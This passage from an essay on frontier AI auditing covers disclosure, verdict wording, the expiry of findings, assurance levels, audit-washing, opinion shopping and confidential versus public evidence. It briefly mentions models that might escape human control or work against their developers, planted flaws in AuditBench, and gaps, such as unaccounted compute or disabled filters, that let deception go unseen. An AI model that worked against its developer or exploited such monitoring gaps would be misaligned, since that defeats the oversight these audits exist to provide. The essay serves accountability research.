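| Object | Version 3 of the program, as the retailer used it for shop-floor jobs from January to June 2027 |
| Criterion | The four-fifths rule |
| Access | Logs of all 5,000 applications and interviews with two recruiters; no access to the program's internals |
| Method | Comparison of selection rates, using applicants' own answers about their sex |
| Finding | The program forwarded 30% of 3,000 men and 21% of 2,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.70, which falls short of the rule |
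| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.77. The audit does not establish what caused the gap |
| Withheld | The retailer removed its cut-off score from the public version. No conclusion depends on it |
| Expiry | 30 June 2028, or earlier if the vendor updates the program or the retailer changes the cut-off |

Without the entry on access, a reader might assume that the auditor had looked inside the program and found nothing wrong there.

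METR (2026) gave this kind of information in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR ran a few tests of its own with ten business days of API access. Readers can tell that much of the evidence came from the company. The evaluation also discloses that METR worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR approved the final wording, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

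Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, and would keep those responses on record. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, which the company could write if the auditor attested that it was fair.

### Wording the verdict

Suppose a developer claims that its chat assistant gave usable help with no more than 20 of 2,000 cyberattack requests in any weekly test. An auditor could reach any of these verdicts:

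| Verdict | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| No problem found | "In three weeks of testing, we found no prompt that got working attack code from the assistant." |
| Claim supported | "The logs are complete, our own reruns matched them, and no week had more than 20 usable answers, so the evidence supports the claim." |
| Claim not supported by this evidence | "The developer sent only 200 of the 2,000 requests each week, so its results do not support the claim, which may still be true." |
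| Unable to conclude | "The developer could not give us the logs for two of the weeks, so we express no opinion on the claim." |

The reliability of a "no problem found" opinion depends on how good the search was. In the AuditBench experiment, the automated auditor missed the planted flaw 64% of the time when using ordinary chat, and each miss could have been reported as "no problem found."

"Not supported" means the auditor saw the developer's evidence and found it too weak. "Unable to conclude" means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge. Neither means the claim is false. If the log for one week showed 31 usable answers, the auditor should instead write that the evidence contradicts the claim.

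METR gave a "not supported" verdict in May 2026, writing of Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. In November, METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low, and added in the same sentence that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Putting the reservation in the same sentence makes the agreement harder to quote alone.

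Financial auditors issue one of four standard opinions. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair, a qualified one that they are fair except for a specified problem, and an adverse one that they are not fair. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor explains why they can't give an opinion. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent. One auditor might therefore write "pass" for what another would call "no problem found".

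A company might also prefer "unable to conclude" to a bad verdict, and withhold the logs to get that result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. In the example, the auditor would give no opinion if the developer had lost the logs in a fire, but could reasonably suspect that the logs were unfavourable if the developer refused to share them.

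### When a finding expires

New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, even if the vendor updates the tool a week after the audit. An AI developer may change its models and filters much more often than once a year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially.

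An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor how a public product behaves. A new arrangement between the US accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents, includes quarterly retesting.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs retesting. If every small update cancelled a finding, audits of a developer that updates often would expire almost as soon as they came out, but if only a new model did, a company could switch off a filter and still keep its favorable report.

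At a minimum, a report should give the dates of its evidence. METR's report on four companies, published in May 2026, gave its assessment window at the top as 16 February to 16 March. Readers could see that it didn't cover anything the companies had started using after 16 March.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues distinguish their four AI Assurance Levels mainly by what the auditor sees and what the auditor takes on trust. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

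| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought and with safety filters on or off; an outline of the safeguards; some internal information | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards |
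| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | The main systems, partly including their internals, with any safeguard removed; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
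| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their internals; training data; all relevant staff and decisions; internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

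The level grades the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Suppose a company says it delays the release of any model that fails its bioweapons test. At level 1, the auditor tests the model and reads the policy, but mostly has to trust the company's account of how it made the release decision. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks the records of that release. At level 3, the auditor watches the company make the decision and can check that it has no undisclosed large models. At level 4, the auditor should be able to detect a violation even if the company faked its records.

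Brundage and colleagues assign level 1 to the best work they knew of at the end of 2025, because it still relied heavily on the company's statements. For example, when METR reviewed the pilot sabotage report, it held only one staff interview to check ten written assurances.

They expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn had some features of one, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but the work covered only the speed of research, so it wasn't a level 2 audit of Anthropic's safety as a whole.

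Level 3 is very difficult for now and level 4 is infeasible, mainly because auditors can't be sure that they have seen everything. Someone can disable a filter with one setting or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden training runs by accounting for all of a company's computing power, but even a small gap in the records could hide one. If the company's chips could do 5 × 10^27 operations in a year and the auditors accounted for 97% of them, the missing 3% would be 1.5 × 10^26, enough to train a model above the threshold in the Illinois law.

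Auditors would also have to monitor the company continuously without exposing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that it was running the audited model, but these proofs still take too much computing power to use at scale. Another technique protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but a trial of it with Anthropic and UK AISI covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

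The institutions for level 3 are missing too. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company they audit, and a body that oversees them. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

The levels are preliminary and based on access and effort, not on measured detection rates. Researchers could test them by giving two teams the same access and comparing their findings, or by planting faults for the teams to find. Until someone does, readers can tell from a level 2 label that the auditor looked harder than at level 1, but not how many fewer faults the auditor is likely to miss.

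### The criterion audit

An assurance level doesn't specify what the auditor should check. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* borrows a stricter approach from financial auditing, which it calls the criterion audit. An independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions drawn from a law or standard. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to decide whether the system meets it. The auditor must have standard training and accreditation, and must publish at least some of the results.

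The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the documents that the company submits for each criterion and forms an initial opinion. The auditor next checks whether the evidence is genuine, for example by watching an employee repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes which criteria the system met, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, and the system gets a certificate showing whether it passed.

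The paper applies this to New York's hiring law with 14 criteria. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, which is all the law requires. Three require someone at the company to be accountable for bias, and three require a risk assessment. One criterion is that the accountable person has actually done the job. As evidence, the vendor of the CV-screening program might submit minutes showing that this person delayed an update, and the auditor could check the release log to see whether the delay happened.

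The company normally runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. This makes it practical to audit dozens of tools, but it leaves more room for rubber-stamping than if auditors ran the tests themselves. Because the criteria come from the law, they have the same gaps. New York sets no minimum ratio, so a program with a ratio of 0.70 could pass if the vendor calculated and disclosed it properly. An applicant who saw the certificate might well conclude that the program was fair.

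### Audit-washing and opinion shopping

Critics call this kind of false reassurance "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, warns that a poor audit can do harm by excusing the problems it was supposed to expose. It describes an outside assessment of Google's privacy practices, which US regulators often require in settlements. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company with modest goals can do well.

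In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and the auditors' 89-page final report in 2020 was scathing. But Facebook had not committed to acting on the findings, and said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. The audit gave critics detailed evidence, but a company can claim credit for submitting to a harsh audit and then ignore much of it, so audit reports should also record what the company did about earlier findings.

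A company can also look for a lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. This can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious fault. A company that hires one of them has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it can hire all five in secret and publish only the best report, its chance rises to

1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

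If each audit were publicly announced at the start, a company that commissioned five audits and published only one would find it harder to hide the other four reports, because people would ask about them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't negotiate for a narrower scope or easier tests. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15%, but that might be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

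### Who oversees the auditors

Someone has to enforce standard terms. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and additional qualifications for subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would help the field draw on academic researchers. California's registry of auditors and ISO/IEC 42006 are early steps towards accreditation, but neither tests whether an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a model.

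One proposal is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US set up after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval. It could inspect audits, have a second team redo some of them, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. To keep any one group from controlling it, several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

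Accounting also shows the limits of this remedy. Conflicts of interest persisted after the post-Enron reforms, and many people still expect an audit to guarantee the absence of fraud, which auditors don't promise. The accounting scholar Michael Power described a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust a company rely on its auditors, then want someone to check the auditors too. An overseer can inspect auditors' work against agreed standards, but it would struggle to decide which of two auditors was right about an unsettled scientific question.

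Many of those who want stricter rules would benefit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both satisfy the White House accord with audits of very different rigour, and calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan, who made the similar appeal on Federal News Network, is a vice president at A-LIGN, which sells ISO 42001 audits, according to the firm's staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*. The criterion audit comes from employees of BABL AI, a for-profit firm that has used it for New York audits since 2022. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI.

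These people know the work well, and their arguments may still be right. But established firms gain much more from rules that keep competitors out, such as expensive accreditation, than from rules that restrict their own business, such as a ban on developers choosing their own auditors. Lawmakers should therefore be more cautious when an audit firm proposes the first kind of rule. Desai does recognise one of the risks, that costly audits could exclude smaller developers.

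### Public evidence or confidential audits

All of these remedies assume that auditors can see secret evidence and publish a conclusion that others accept. Brundage and colleagues argue that there is no good alternative, because public transparency alone can't establish whether a frontier developer is safe. Publishing some details would help criminals get around safeguards, and other details are legitimate trade secrets. Companies also have systems that the public never sees. Even if companies published more, most readers would need an expert to interpret it. Investors rely on accountants for similar reasons.

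Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI auditors have no settled standards to apply. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on investigating the risk as scientists would, and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

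Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

METR's experience gives the argument some support. An earlier post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, describes how METR had to justify each question to the four companies in its risk report by linking it to a specific danger. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When METR could consult more widely, colleagues raised many new considerations, so confidentiality had kept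 out people who could have improved the analysis.

The same post argued that complete openness about AI research would be best, but conceded that a more limited system built on third-party audits was more likely. Cotra also accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out the prompts and code it had used.

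The strongest case against publishing everything came about six weeks after Cotra's essay, with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. If fast progress is part of the danger, publishing evidence that helps competitors go faster could increase that danger. But companies also withhold material that seems much less sensitive. Anthropic could have published its February survey questions without helping a rival build a better model, and readers could then have spotted the questions' flaws without METR's help.

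The two sides are fairly close. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier audits lack detailed, widely accepted criteria, and Cotra wants evaluators to have access to company secrets. They differ mainly on who should be able to check the auditor's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues would be satisfied if another auditor with the unredacted report could reproduce the main steps, while Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view.

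A confidential audit works well when the criterion is clear. If a company promised to run a certain test before release, an auditor can check the records and report whether it did, and the public loses little by not seeing the records. Readers need much more of the evidence when the opinion depends on judgement, such as whether a model is likely to work against its developer. Automated research is the hardest case because the criterion is vague and the best evidence is also the most secret. A second auditor with the same access may be the only real check on the first in that case.
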